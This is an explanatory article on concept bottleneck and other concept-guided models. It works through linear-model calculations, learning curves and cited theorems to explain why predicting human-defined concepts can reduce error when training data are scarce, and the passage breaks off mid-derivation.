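# Why models guided by human-defined concepts can do better when training data are scarce

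## What is a concept-guided model, and what does it mean to need less data?

A radiologist grades knee osteoarthritis by looking for particular signs on an X-ray, such as bone spurs at the edge of the joint and narrowing of the space between the bones. She uses these signs to assign a Kellgren–Lawrence grade, on a standard scale where a higher number means more severe disease. Researchers can train a machine-learning model to do the same job using only X-rays and their grades, or they can also give it the radiologist's notes on the signs. Models given the notes sometimes grade better, especially when there are few X-rays to learn from.

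The input x is the image, the concepts c are the signs, and the label y is the final grade. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used knee X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels, so x was a list of 262,144 brightness values. In that paper, c was ten scores for bone spurs, joint space narrowing and hardened bone in different parts of the knee, and y was a single number.

A concept is a property of the input that people have defined and can label separately from the final answer, such as wing colour in a photograph of a bird. A concept-guided model is any model trained with concept labels as well as final labels, while a standard model is trained on inputs and final labels only.

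### The bottleneck and how to train it

The best-known concept-guided model is the concept bottleneck model, which has two parts. A function g, usually a large neural network, turns an image x into predicted concepts. A smaller function f turns those concepts into a predicted label y, so y = f(g(x)).

The function f receives only the ten scores from g, not the image, so two X-rays with the same scores get the same grade even if they differ in other ways. People need to label the concepts only in the training images, because the model predicts the concepts for new X-rays.

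Koh and colleagues compared three ways to fit the two parts. In the table below, L_Y is the error on the label, L_C is the total error across all concepts, and Σ is a sum over the training examples.

| Training scheme | Fitting g (image to concepts) | Fitting f (concepts to label) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | minimise Σ L_C(g(x), c) | minimise Σ L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | minimise Σ L_C(g(x), c) | minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
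| Joint | minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] over f and g together | (same loss) |

Independent training fits f on the radiologist's own scores. f and g don't need to share examples, since f could learn from old records that contain scores and grades but no image. The drawback is that f learns from true concepts but then has to work with g's imperfect predictions. Sequential training avoids this mismatch by fitting f on g's predictions, so f can learn, for instance, to put little weight on a concept that g predicts badly. In joint training, the error on the label also feeds back into g and can change what g computes.

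The weight λ sets how much the concept labels count in joint training. As λ approaches zero, the concept term vanishes, leaving the standard model's loss. The middle layer still holds ten numbers, but the loss no longer ties them to concepts such as bone spurs. When λ is very large, g ends up roughly as it would if trained on the concept labels alone, and only f is left to fit the grades, as in sequential training. Useful values lie between these extremes and depend on the task. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for knees and λ = 0.01 for birds. With a small λ, the predicted concept values can also carry other information about the label, which researchers call concept leakage.

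### Models without a strict bottleneck

A model can train on concept labels without computing its prediction from the concepts. A multitask model computes one set of internal features from the image, then uses them to predict the concepts and the label separately. Its loss, like the joint loss, has a label term and a weighted concept term. But the predicted label no longer depends on the predicted concepts, so if a radiologist overwrites a predicted bone spur, the grade doesn't change.

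In a multitask model, the concept labels can only shape the shared features, so this model is a useful comparison for a bottleneck model. If it does as well as the bottleneck on a small training set, the benefit probably comes from the concept labels, and there is no need to predict the final label from the concepts alone.

Hybrid models keep the path through the concepts and add a second path from the input to the label. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe all of these models with three functions. The first maps x to the concepts c, the second maps x to another quantity z, and the third maps c and z together to the label. Depending on the hybrid, z may be a vector of unnamed numbers or a switch that selects which of several learned rules to apply to the concepts.

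Hybrids have the extra path because people can seldom write down a complete concept set, one that covers everything in the image relevant to the label. A strict bottleneck loses whatever the list leaves out. Debot and Marra note that with z, hybrids often perform about as well as standard models, whatever concepts their designers chose. But a hybrid can also end up relying entirely on z, which makes it effectively a standard model.

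| Model | Path from image to label |
|---|---|
| Standard | x → y |
| Concept bottleneck | x → c → y |
| Multitask | c ← x → y |
| Hybrid | x → (c, z) → y |

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were predicting named properties, then usually called attributes, before deep networks became the standard method for image recognition. In 2009 Kumar and colleagues used attributes to recognise faces, and Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling used them to identify animals. Scarce data were part of the motive from the start, because a system that has learned stripes and hooves from other animals might recognise a zebra from a description without training on any zebra pictures.

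Networks trained end to end, straight from pixels to label, soon became more accurate than these systems. Koh and colleagues think this led people to believe that a model must give up accuracy to work through concepts. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper on organising concepts into hierarchies, points to a more practical obstacle, the need to label the concepts of every training example. The belief and the labelling were probably both obstacles.

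Concept layers came back around 2018 in a few specialised systems, including one for diagnosing retinal diseases. In 2020, Koh and colleagues showed how to convert almost any image network into a concept-guided model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a concept loss. The converted models were nearly as accurate as standard ones, and slightly more accurate on knee X-rays.

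The literature has grown fast since then. Of the works surveyed in *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), 2 date from 2020 and 50 from 2025. The survey sorts more than a hundred of them by four design features: how the model takes in its input, where its concepts come from, how it gets from concepts to an output, and how it is trained. More than 80 per cent deal only with images. Joint and sequential training are both common, and no training scheme dominates.

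For questions about data, the survey's most useful distinction is between the semantics of the concepts (which ones to use and what they mean) and their grounding (how the model learns to detect them in an input). In the knee model, radiologists supply both. Many newer models get their list of concepts from a language model and detect them with CLIP, a network pretrained on images paired with text, so nobody has to label concepts by hand. Such a model may need few labelled images for its own task because it draws on a very large number of images from elsewhere. The knee model reduces the need for data in a different way. Knab and colleagues classified the designs but did not benchmark them, so the survey does not show which designs need less data.

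### Error on a small sample

To find out whether one model needs less data than another, researchers compare their learning curves. A learning curve plots test performance against the number of training examples, n. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define its value at n as the error to expect on new data, averaged over all the training sets of that size that one might have drawn. The averaging matters most at the small end, where one lucky draw of fifty X-rays can move the result a good deal. (Many neural-network researchers use the same term for a plot of error against training time, which is something else.)

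Error usually falls as n grows, but not always smoothly. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested a large collection of learning curves, mostly from classical methods on tabular data. In about 14 per cent of them, to a statistically significant degree, either more data increased the error somewhere along the curve or the gains did not taper off in the usual way. A comparison at a single value of n is therefore weak evidence about other values.

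The amount by which a trained model's error exceeds that of the best possible predictor is its excess error. Learning theorists split it in two:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the shortfall of the best model of the chosen type. If the label depends on something that no model of that type can take into account, more data will not reduce this error. Estimation error is the further shortfall that arises because the training procedure had to pick a model of that type using only n examples. A very flexible model tends to have a large estimation error on a small sample because it can overfit, which means fitting accidents of the training set, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its films.

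*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) treats approximation and estimation error as the statistician's bias and variance under other names. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) more carefully describes the pairs as similar but not the same. Either way, learning from few examples depends on the balance between approximation and estimation error. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet found that this balance governs small-scale learning, while large-scale learning also depends on the amount of computation required.

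A small calculation makes the balance visible. Suppose that a label depends linearly on 100 measurements, plus random noise with variance 1. A full model estimates all 100 coefficients by least squares. A restricted model uses only ten fixed summaries of the measurements, and these miss a part of the signal with variance 0.1. For measurements with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give the expected excess error exactly:

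- full model: σ²d / (n − d − 1)
- restricted model: B + r(σ² + B) / (n − r − 1)

The noise variance σ² is 1, the number of measurements d is 100, the number of summaries r is 10, and the missing signal B is 0.1. The full model has no approximation error. For the restricted model, B is the approximation error and the other term is the estimation error.

| Training examples | Full model | Restricted model (approximation + estimation) |
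|---|---|---|
| 201 | 1.000 | 0.100 + 0.058 = 0.158 |
| 1,001 | 0.111 | 0.100 + 0.011 = 0.111 |
| 5,001 | 0.020 | 0.100 + 0.002 = 0.102 |

With 201 examples, the restricted model has less than a sixth of the full model's excess error. The curves cross at 1,001 examples, after which the missing signal adds more error than the extra coefficients do. In general, the curves cross at n = d + 1 + σ²(d − r)/B. They cross later when the summaries miss less of the signal, and never cross if the summaries miss none. Viering and Loog cite a comparison on real data in which the curves for logistic regression and decision trees crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression, the simpler method, ahead on small samples.

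Mourtada (2019) proved in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that if the true relation is linear and its coefficients could be anything, no method can guarantee a lower expected error than least squares. The full model's trouble with 201 examples is therefore not specific to least squares. Mourtada also showed that Gaussian measurements are close to the easiest case. The restricted model does better only because someone chose good summaries beforehand.

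In one respect, the calculation overstates how well concept-guided models do. The restricted model is given its ten summaries, but a real concept-guided model has to learn g from the same few images. The calculation is still useful for thinking about hybrids, where adding z reduces B but leaves more to estimate.

### What "less data" can mean

The table compares the two models' accuracy at the same number of examples. Data efficiency instead measures how few examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy. The restricted model gets its excess error down to 0.158 with 201 examples, while the full model needs about 735, or 3.7 times as many.

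That ratio changes with the target accuracy. It falls to 2.2 at the accuracy the restricted model reaches with 401 examples. For a target of 0.05 there is no ratio, because the restricted model never gets there, while the full model does with about 2,100 examples. A claim that a model "needs a quarter of the data" should therefore specify the accuracy. Koh and colleagues, for example, report that a sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the knee X-rays to match the accuracy of a standard model trained on all of them.

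A large saving in examples also doesn't imply a large gain in accuracy. Where a learning curve is nearly flat, a tiny difference in error can correspond to thousands of examples. The full model, for instance, needs about 5,000 more examples to cut its excess error by 0.01 from its level at 5,001 examples. Poorly suited training settings can also make a model appear to need more data than it does. Viering and Loog recommend retuning these settings at every sample size, because those that work well for a large training set may work badly for a small one.

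A concept-guided model may not take less work to train, even if it needs fewer images, because each image needs extra labels. Suppose the figures of 201 and 735 examples came from two real knee models. If each X-ray for the concept-guided model needs ten concept labels and a grade, its 201 X-rays need 2,211 labels. The other model's 735 X-rays need only grades, or 735 labels. The concept-guided model would then use a little over a quarter as many X-rays but about three times as many labels.

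Which count is the right one depends on prices. If it costs m to obtain and grade one X-ray, and a further q to label its concepts, the concept-guided model is cheaper when 201(m + q) is less than 735m, or when q is below about 2.7m. Koh and colleagues described this trade with medicine in mind, where a new example may require an invasive procedure on a patient, while a doctor who is already reading the image can add a few notes at little extra cost. The trade is less favourable for bird photographs, because another picture is cheap and each one in the dataset they used has 312 attributes to label.

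## Why can predicting concepts first reduce error on a small sample?

Unlike the restricted model in the last section, a concept bottleneck has to learn its own summaries, and errors in those summaries could cancel its later gains. In an appendix, Koh and colleagues compare the errors with the gains for the case where every relation is linear and least squares gives exact answers.

### The linear model

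The input X is a list of d numbers with a Gaussian distribution and the same variance σ_X² in every direction. There are k concepts and one label:

- C = XB + ε₁
- Y = Cb + ε₂

The matrix B holds the weights that turn inputs into concepts, and b holds the k weights that turn concepts into the label. The noise ε₁ has variance σ_C² in each concept, and the noise ε₂ in the label has variance σ_Y². For the knee model, σ_C² would be the variation in a bone-spur score that the X-ray does not explain, and σ_Y² would be the variation in the grade that the scores do not explain. To simplify the algebra, Koh and colleagues require the columns of B to be perpendicular and have length 1, and the squared weights in b to sum to 1.

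Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = Xv + ε, where v = Bb and ε has variance σ_C² + σ_Y². Even a predictor with the exact weights v would have that much squared error. A model with weights w adds σ_X²‖w − v‖² to this error, so the procedure that estimates v better has the lower error.

The standard model regresses Y directly on X. With X now standing for the table of all n training inputs, its estimate misses v by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, which is the part of the noise that happens to look like an effect of the inputs. For Gaussian inputs, the average result is the full model's formula from the last section, with the two noise variances added together:

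standard excess error = (σ_C² + σ_Y²) · d / (n − d − 1).

When n is much larger than d, this is about (σ_C² + σ_Y²)/n for each of the d coefficients.

The bottleneck in this analysis uses independent training. One regression of C on X estimates B from n cases, and a second regression of Y on C estimates b from n other cases. Their product misses v by

B̂b̂ − Bb = B(b̂ − b) + (B̂ − B)b + (B̂ − B)(b̂ − b).

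When we square this, the cross terms average to zero because the noise in one sample is independent of the noise in the other, so three contributions remain.

| What the model gets wrong | Contribution to the bottleneck's excess error |
|---|---|
| Label weights b | σ_Y² · σ_X²/(σ_X² + σ_C²) · k/(n − k − 1) |
| Concept weights B | σ_C² · d/(n − d − 1) |
| Both together | σ_Y² · σ_C²/(σ_X² + σ_C²) · k/(n − k − 1) · d/(n − d − 1) |

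The last entry in the table corrects a slip in the paper, which has a 1 in place of the first k. The k is needed because the error in B̂ has k independent columns, one per concept, and the calculation has to add up a contribution from each. The slip doesn't affect the paper's conclusion, because this entry shrinks like 1/n² while the other two shrink like 1/n.

As n grows, the ratio of the bottleneck's excess error to the standard model's approaches

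[σ_Y² · σ_X²/(σ_X² + σ_C²) · k/d + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

which is at most [(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²). This upper limit is Koh and colleagues' Proposition 1.

### Where the saving comes from

Noise in the concepts and noise in the label both add error to all d coefficients of the standard model, whereas in the bottleneck the label's noise affects only the k coefficients that connect concepts to the label. The concepts' noise adds as much error as in the standard model, because the bottleneck still has to learn how the d inputs relate to the concepts. The bottleneck therefore reduces only the error from the label's noise, and the reduction is large when there are few concepts and the input determines them closely.

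With 100 inputs and five concepts, the bottleneck can reduce error even though it estimates 505 weights and the standard model only 100. Each training case gives it five extra numbers to learn from, and the label depends on only one combination of the five concept predictions. Since the squared weights in b sum to 1, the errors in the five concept predictions combine to give the error of a single regression.

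The result depends on scoring only the label. Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, analysed a jointly trained linear bottleneck and counted errors on the concepts as well as the label. For N inputs, K concepts and M outputs, the leading term of the error is (M + N)K/2n, or 252.5/n for the numbers above. An ordinary regression from 100 inputs to one label has 50/n. The bottleneck's error is larger by this measure because it has more to predict. For a multitask linear network, their formula also gives 252.5/n with five hidden units, and 255/n with ten. This is some reason to think that most of the benefit comes from the concept labels and little from the bottleneck itself.

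### A worked example

Take 100 inputs and five concepts, with σ_X² = 1, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1.

| n | Standard | Bottleneck | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.111 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.984 |
| 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| 10,000 | 0.0111 | 0.0015 | 0.132 | 0.0096 |

At n = 200, errors in the label weights contribute 0.023 to the bottleneck's excess error, errors in the concept weights contribute 0.101, and their product contributes 0.002. About four fifths of the excess error therefore comes from learning to detect the concepts. If someone supplied the five correct directions in advance, as with the restricted model in the last section, the excess error would be 1.1 × 5/194, or 0.028.

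The ratio hardly changes with n and has a limit of 0.132, so in relative terms the bottleneck helps about as much with 10,000 cases as with 200. But the absolute gain falls from 0.98 to less than 0.01. An experimenter whose results vary by a few hundredths between runs would see a big advantage at 200 cases and none at 10,000. An advantage that seems to exist only for small samples may therefore be proportionally constant, with an absolute gain too small to measure in larger samples. The two curves in this example never cross, unlike those in the last section, because here the concepts leave nothing out.

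Noise in the concepts matters much more than n. If the inputs determine the concepts exactly (σ_C² = 0), the limiting ratio is k/d, or 0.05. It rises to 0.51 when σ_C² = 1 and to 0.91 when σ_C² = 10, because learning from concepts that the inputs barely determine is almost as hard as learning from the label itself.

The standard model's 1.111 also deserves some suspicion. The predictable part of the label has variance 1, so a model that ignored the inputs and always predicted the average would have an excess error of only 1. Plain least squares with 200 cases and 100 coefficients is worse than useless here. A sensible analyst would use something like ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, and with the best amount of shrinkage the standard model's excess error falls to about 0.43. That is still more than three times the bottleneck's 0.127, but it is a long way from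 nine times. (Shrinkage could help the bottleneck too.)

### Does the bottleneck only win because it gets more data?

In the table, the bottleneck uses twice as many cases as the standard model because it fits each stage on its own sample of n. When n is 200, it uses 200 inputs with concept labels and another 200 records of concepts and labels. A standard model given 400 cases has an excess error of 0.37, or about 0.25 with the best shrinkage. Both are well above the bottleneck's 0.127, so the extra cases explain only part of the gap.

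A theorem from a neighbouring field answers the rest of the objection. In *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models*, Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021) studied prediction with privileged information, meaning data that are available during training but not when the model is in use. In their case, these data are measurements taken between a starting point and an outcome. With a single intermediate measurement, their method is the same as the linear bottleneck: regress the intermediate values on the starting values, regress the outcome on the intermediate values, and multiply the coefficients. Both regressions use the same sample. Karlsson and colleagues proved that if the system is linear with Gaussian noise, and the starting point affects the outcome only through the intermediate values, the method is never worse on average than direct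 least squares on the same cases.

A short piece of algebra shows why. Fit the second stage and write the training labels as Y = Cb̂ + r, where r is whatever the concepts failed to explain. Regressing Y on X is the same as regressing Cb̂ on X, which gives B̂b̂, and then adding the regression of r on X:

v̂ = B̂b̂ + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀr.

So the standard estimate is the two-stage estimate plus an extra term, fitted to predict the leftovers r from the inputs. If the concepts are complete, r is pure noise. A dataset with −r in place of r would then have been just as likely and would have given the same B̂ and b̂, but the extra term would have had the opposite sign. The term therefore averages to zero and adds only variance. Statisticians call removing such a term Rao–Blackwellisation, after the theorem that Karlsson and colleagues use.

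In the worked example, fitting both stages on the same 200 cases gives an excess error of about 0.127, as it did with separate samples. Using separate samples mainly simplified the algebra, so the two models can fairly be compared at equal n. The standard model, fitted by least squares, needs about 970 cases to match the bottleneck model at 200 (4.8 times as many) and about 7,100 to match it at 1,000 (7.1 times as many). The ratio approaches 7.6 as n grows.

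### What the analysis assumes

The most important assumption is completeness. If the label depends on something in the input that the concepts miss, then r contains signal as well as noise, and the two-stage fit discards both, which adds approximation error. Karlsson and colleagues violated this assumption in a simulation by letting the outcome depend directly on the starting values. The two-stage method got worse as this dependence grew, but it still did as well as direct regression while the dependence was slight, because a small omission can add less error than the reduction in variance removes.

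One possible remedy is a hybrid that leaves some units of the concept layer without labels. Hayashi and Sawada (2024) showed in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* that, for a linear network with a single middle layer, this hybrid has a lower Bayesian error than a model in which every unit of that layer has a labelled concept.

Individual stages can be nonlinear even when the outcome is a linear function of the input. In an example from Karlsson and colleagues, the intermediate value is the square of a positive input, and the outcome is the square root of the intermediate value plus noise. Direct regression fits this relationship correctly. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, fitting two linear stages gives a slope that approaches about 0.94 as the sample grows, while the true slope is 1. This bias is small, but it can build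 up over a longer chain. Karlsson and colleagues also forecast fine-particle pollution in China, using measurements from the hours in between as privileged data. Their method beat direct regression at every sample size for forecasts six hours ahead but was consistently worse for forecasts 24 hours ahead. They suspect that errors compounded from step to step.

Some nonlinear cases are tractable. Jung and Johansson (2022), in *Efficient learning of nonlinear prediction models with time-series privileged information*, extended the guarantee to systems whose observations are nonlinear functions of hidden variables, provided that the analyst knows those functions up to a linear transformation. For neural networks in general, theorists mostly have upper bounds of the form

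error on new data ≤ error on training data + O(√(complexity / N)),

where N is the number of training examples and complexity measures how many different functions the model can represent. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) applies such a bound to a bottleneck with an additional constraint on its representation. The constraint lowers the complexity term but may raise the training error, and the bound improves if the first change is larger than the second. A lower bound of this kind doesn't guarantee a more accurate model, as the paper acknowledges.

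The conditions on B and b matter little. If two concepts overlap, so that the columns of B are not at right angles, the contribution from the label weights is still at most σ_Y² · k/(n − k − 1). If the squared weights in b do not sum to 1, their sum multiplies σ_C².

A more serious restriction is that neither model has a finite expected error until the sample size n exceeds d + 1, because with fewer cases least squares cannot reliably determine d coefficients. Koh and colleagues had 36,369 knee images, far fewer than the number of pixels in each image, so the formulas cannot describe a regression on raw pixels. The formulas fit better when a pretrained network has already reduced each image to a manageable number of features and only the last layers are left to train. Hayashi and Sawada make the same point about their own linear results in the 2023 paper.

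### Concepts as directions in a pretrained embedding

Even a list of features can have more entries than the training set has examples. In *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024) analysed this case for models built on CLIP. Such a model starts from an embedding, the list of d numbers that the pretrained network computes for an image. Each concept is a direction in the embedding space, which the network can compute from a phrase such as "floppy ears". An image's score on the concept depends on how far its embedding points in that direction. Nobody has to train a concept detector, which removes the largest term in the worked example, the 0.101 for learning B.

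Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also propose a formal definition of a concept set. They treat a concept as a function that gives each input a degree of membership between 0 and 1, since people's categories often have blurred edges (a sink is only just a kitchen utensil). Let R_n be a model's expected loss after training on n examples. Adding a new concept to a list, which may be empty, produces a concept set if there are two sample sizes N₀ ≤ N₁ such that

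- for every n ≥ N₀, the model with the new concept has a lower R_n than the model with the old list (they call this expressiveness);
- for every n ≤ N₁, the model with the new concept has a lower R_n than the model trained on the inputs directly (they call this model-aware inductive bias).

The definition therefore requires an advantage on small samples. A list of properties that a radiologist finds meaningful, but that doesn't help a model trained on few X-rays, would not count as a concept set for that model. The definition is useful for grading lists of concepts, but it isn't evidence that human concepts help. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar recognise that this is an empirical question.

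Their Theorem 1 then compares two models. The baseline fits the label directly on the embedding. There is no noise, the embeddings have no preferred direction, and n is smaller than d, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly and the baseline takes the smallest. If the signal has variance 1, the baseline's error is R_b = 1 − n/d. For a model with |C| concepts, the theorem gives

R_C = [1 − n(d − |C|) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] · R_b + n · [1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] · ε.

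The misspecification, ε, is the squared length of the part of the true weights that no combination of the concept directions can reproduce. If the concepts cover everything relevant, ε is zero and the concept model always has the lower error, by a margin that widens as |C| gets smaller. The multiplier on ε grows with n, from 0.19 at ten examples to 0.99 at ninety when d = 100. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar conclude that designers should look for a short list of concepts that misses little, and that a longer list becomes worthwhile as data accumulate.

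### A problem in the proof

The theorem is meant to describe a model that computes concept scores and then fits the label to them. One line of the proof replaces (CX)†, the pseudoinverse of the product CX, with X†C†, the product of the separate pseudoinverses. (The pseudoinverse is the matrix that gives the smallest least-squares solution.) The two are equal only under special conditions, which this setting does not satisfy.

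A case with two features and one training example shows the difference. Suppose the label equals the first feature, which is also the only concept. The training example has features (1, 1) and label 1. The baseline uses the smallest weights that fit, which are (0.5, 0.5). A model that fits the label to the concept score gets a weight of 1, which is correct. The formula in the proof instead removes the part of the baseline's weights that lies outside the concept, leaving (0.5, 0). Theorem 1 therefore gives the error of a different procedure, which is training the baseline and then projecting its weights onto the span of the concepts.

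For the model that refits, an exact formula already existed. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the error of least squares on any chosen subset of Gaussian features. When there are at least two more examples than concepts, and no noise, it matches the restricted model's formula from the last section, with ε in place of B:

ε · [1 + k/(n − k − 1)].

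The table below uses 100 dimensions and ten concepts, and gives errors as shares of the signal.

| n | Baseline | Projected, ε = 0 | Refitted, ε = 0 | Projected, ε = 0.1 | Refitted, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.84 | infinite |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

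With a complete set of concepts and no noise, ten examples determine ten weights exactly, so refitting removes all the error, while projection removes less than a tenth of it. Good concepts can therefore reduce error much more than Theorem 1 suggests. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar used refitting in their experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs, so they tested a better procedure than the one their formula describes.

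Refitting is also more fragile than projection. If the concepts miss a tenth of the signal, the expected error at ten examples is infinite, because some draws of ten examples barely determine the weights, and the missing signal then makes them very inaccurate. Label noise would have the same effect. Projection never produces errors that large, and a little shrinkage would protect the refitted model too. By twenty examples the risk is mostly gone and refitting does much better than projection. At ninety examples the baseline, with an error of 0.10, is better than either concept model with ε = 0.1.

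Keeping the list of concepts short is still good advice, and for a stronger reason than the theorem gives. If a designer with ten examples and a complete set of ten concepts adds ten superfluous ones, the projected model's error rises only from 0.82 to 0.83, but the refitted model's error rises from 0 to 0.50. The role of ε does need restating, because for a refitted model the multiplier on ε falls as n grows, from 2.1 at twenty examples to 1.1 at ninety. Missing concepts matter more on a large sample only relative to the baseline, whose error keeps falling while the concept model's error cannot fall below ε.

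### How much depends on choosing the right concepts

All of these gains assume that ε is small, which requires knowing which directions matter. *VLG-CBM* (2024), a paper on using vision-language models to guide the training of concept bottlenecks, gives an error bound for random concept directions that is proportional to 1 − k/d, so ten random directions out of 100 could miss nine tenths of the signal.

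Belkin and colleagues' formulas show how the choice of directions affects error when the sample is small. With twenty examples, 100 dimensions and no noise, a model that uses all 100 features has an error of 0.80. A model trained on the same examples but limited to ten well-chosen directions has zero error. If the ten directions are instead chosen at random, the error averages 1.9, almost twice that of always predicting the mean.

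## In what sense is concept supervision a regulariser?

A regulariser is anything in training that favours some solutions over others so as to reduce error on new data, usually at the price of a looser fit to the training data. The textbook example is weight decay, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss. Written next to the joint concept loss, it looks much the same:

- weight decay: Σ L_Y + μ‖w‖²
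- joint concept training: Σ [L_Y + λ L_C]

Each loss has an extra term that doesn't measure the fit to the grades, scaled by a strength, μ or λ, that the designer chooses. A network can fit every grade and still have enormous weights or get the bone spurs wrong. The extra term is then large, and training moves away from that network.

But the weight-decay term depends only on the weights, while the concept term also depends on a radiologist's labels for each X-ray. Labelling ten concepts on each of 500 X-rays adds 5,000 measurements. In Bayesian terms, weight decay is a prior belief that the weights are small, and concept labels are evidence. This evidence can make a large difference. In the last section's example with 200 cases, the bottleneck's excess error was less than a third of the standard model's, even when the standard model used the best shrinkage.

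The two terms also behave differently as the amount of data increases. If μ is fixed, the weight-decay term stays about the same size while the sum of label errors grows, so weight decay has less influence. The concept term grows along with the label term, so its relative influence is about the same with a million images as with a hundred. If the concepts conflict with the label, more data won't reduce the concept term's influence relative to the label term.

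### Four ways to reduce error

Calling concept supervision a regulariser does not explain how it reduces error. Concept labels could rule out bad predictors, add information about each example, help the network pick out relevant features, or make training easier.

*Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (Li, Zia and colleagues, 2018) uses a tiny network to illustrate how concept supervision can rule out bad predictors. The true network computes a hidden value h = max(0, x − 2) and an output y = max(0, 3h − 7). A wrong network computes h = max(0, 3x − 1) and y = max(0, h − 10). (The paper prints two of the weights in the wrong order, which is corrected here.)

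| x | True h | True y | Wrong h | Wrong y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 4 |

If the training set contains only x = 1, 2 and 3, the two networks can be told apart by their hidden values but not by the labels. Li and colleagues measure generalisation as the fraction of networks with low training error that also have low error on new data. Labelling the hidden value raises this fraction if it removes a larger proportion of the bad networks than of the good ones. It need not remove every bad network, since one that computes h correctly and then always outputs 0 still fits every label in the training set.

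In this example the labels for h both restrict the choice of network and add information. When the class label already determines the concept, concept labels can still restrict the network, but they add no information about individual examples. Li and colleagues define intermediate concepts this way. Since "tree" follows from "maple", labelling a photograph "tree" as well as "maple" adds only the general knowledge that maples are trees. Yet they found that such coarse labels improved recognition of the finer classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Extra information about individual images can't explain that gain. A bone-spur score, by contrast, can add information about an individual knee, because two knees with the same grade can have different spurs.

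*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) gives the classic account of how additional labels help a network find useful features. In one experiment, a small network learned to predict a steering direction from a 32-pixel strip of simulated road. Training it on the same images to predict eight other quantities as well, such as the positions of the road's edges, cut the steering error by 16 per cent relative to the best single-task network and by 28 per cent relative to the average one. Six of the nine outputs improved significantly.

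Another experiment ranked 14,199 pneumonia patients by risk of death. The network's inputs were 30 measurements available before admission to hospital, and its extra outputs were 35 laboratory results that usually arrive later. Adding these outputs reduced the error at all five risk cut-offs Caruana tried, significantly at three. Caruana also tested whether extra outputs would help even if they were irrelevant to the main task, and concluded that the benefit came from the information in them.

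*Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation* (Caruana, 1994) lists five mechanisms behind such gains. In one of them, two tasks depend on the same hidden feature. When data are few or noisy, a network trained on only one task has trouble telling which inputs matter for that feature. Adding the other task provides a better training signal for the feature, which the paper calls data amplification, and this helps the network select the right inputs. Feature selection is therefore better seen as one effect of the extra information than as a competing explanation for the gains.

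Optimisation can be made easier without new information. Li and colleagues describe an earlier method, Deeply Supervised Nets, which speeds up training by attaching the same final label to the hidden layers as to the output.

| Mechanism | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Fewer admissible predictors | Concepts that the label already determines still help; the fit to the training labels may loosen while test error falls |
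| Extra information per example | The gain shrinks as concept labels get noisier, and disappears if someone shuffles them among the images |
| Better feature selection | Connections to relevant inputs grow relative to the others; the gain is larger when there are more irrelevant inputs |
| Easier optimisation | The standard model has a higher training loss, and catches up with longer or better-tuned training |

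No single observation in the table is decisive. Shuffling, for example, would also destroy any gain from feature selection.

In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the standard model had the same narrow layer as the bottleneck model but no concept loss. Removing that layer made no significant difference to its label error, so squeezing the image through a few numbers didn't help in itself. Multitask training on the concepts and the label did reduce the error. This suggests that the concept labels helped, but it doesn't show whether they did so by adding information or by making training easier.

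### The localisation theorem

Some recent papers try to prove that concept supervision works by restricting the choice of predictor. *ConceptM3oE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a hybrid model that classifies brain tumours from microscope slides. Its concepts include dead tissue and densely packed cells. The paper's theorem has five steps.

1. Let H be the set of all predictors that the network could become. For a predictor h, let R(h) be its average label loss on new cases and R̂(h) its average label loss on the n training cases.
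2. Let C(h) be the weighted concept loss of h on new cases. Keep only the predictors with C(h) ≤ τ, and call this smaller set H_τ.
3. From H_τ, choose the predictor ĥ with the lowest training loss on the label.
4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training loss and true loss of every predictor in H_τ differ by at most Δ = 2ℜ(H_τ) + B√(ln(2/δ)/2n). Here B is the largest possible loss and ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, explained below.
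5. The true loss of ĥ is at most its training loss plus Δ. Its training loss is no higher than that of the best predictor in H_τ, which is at most that predictor's true loss plus Δ.

Putting these together gives

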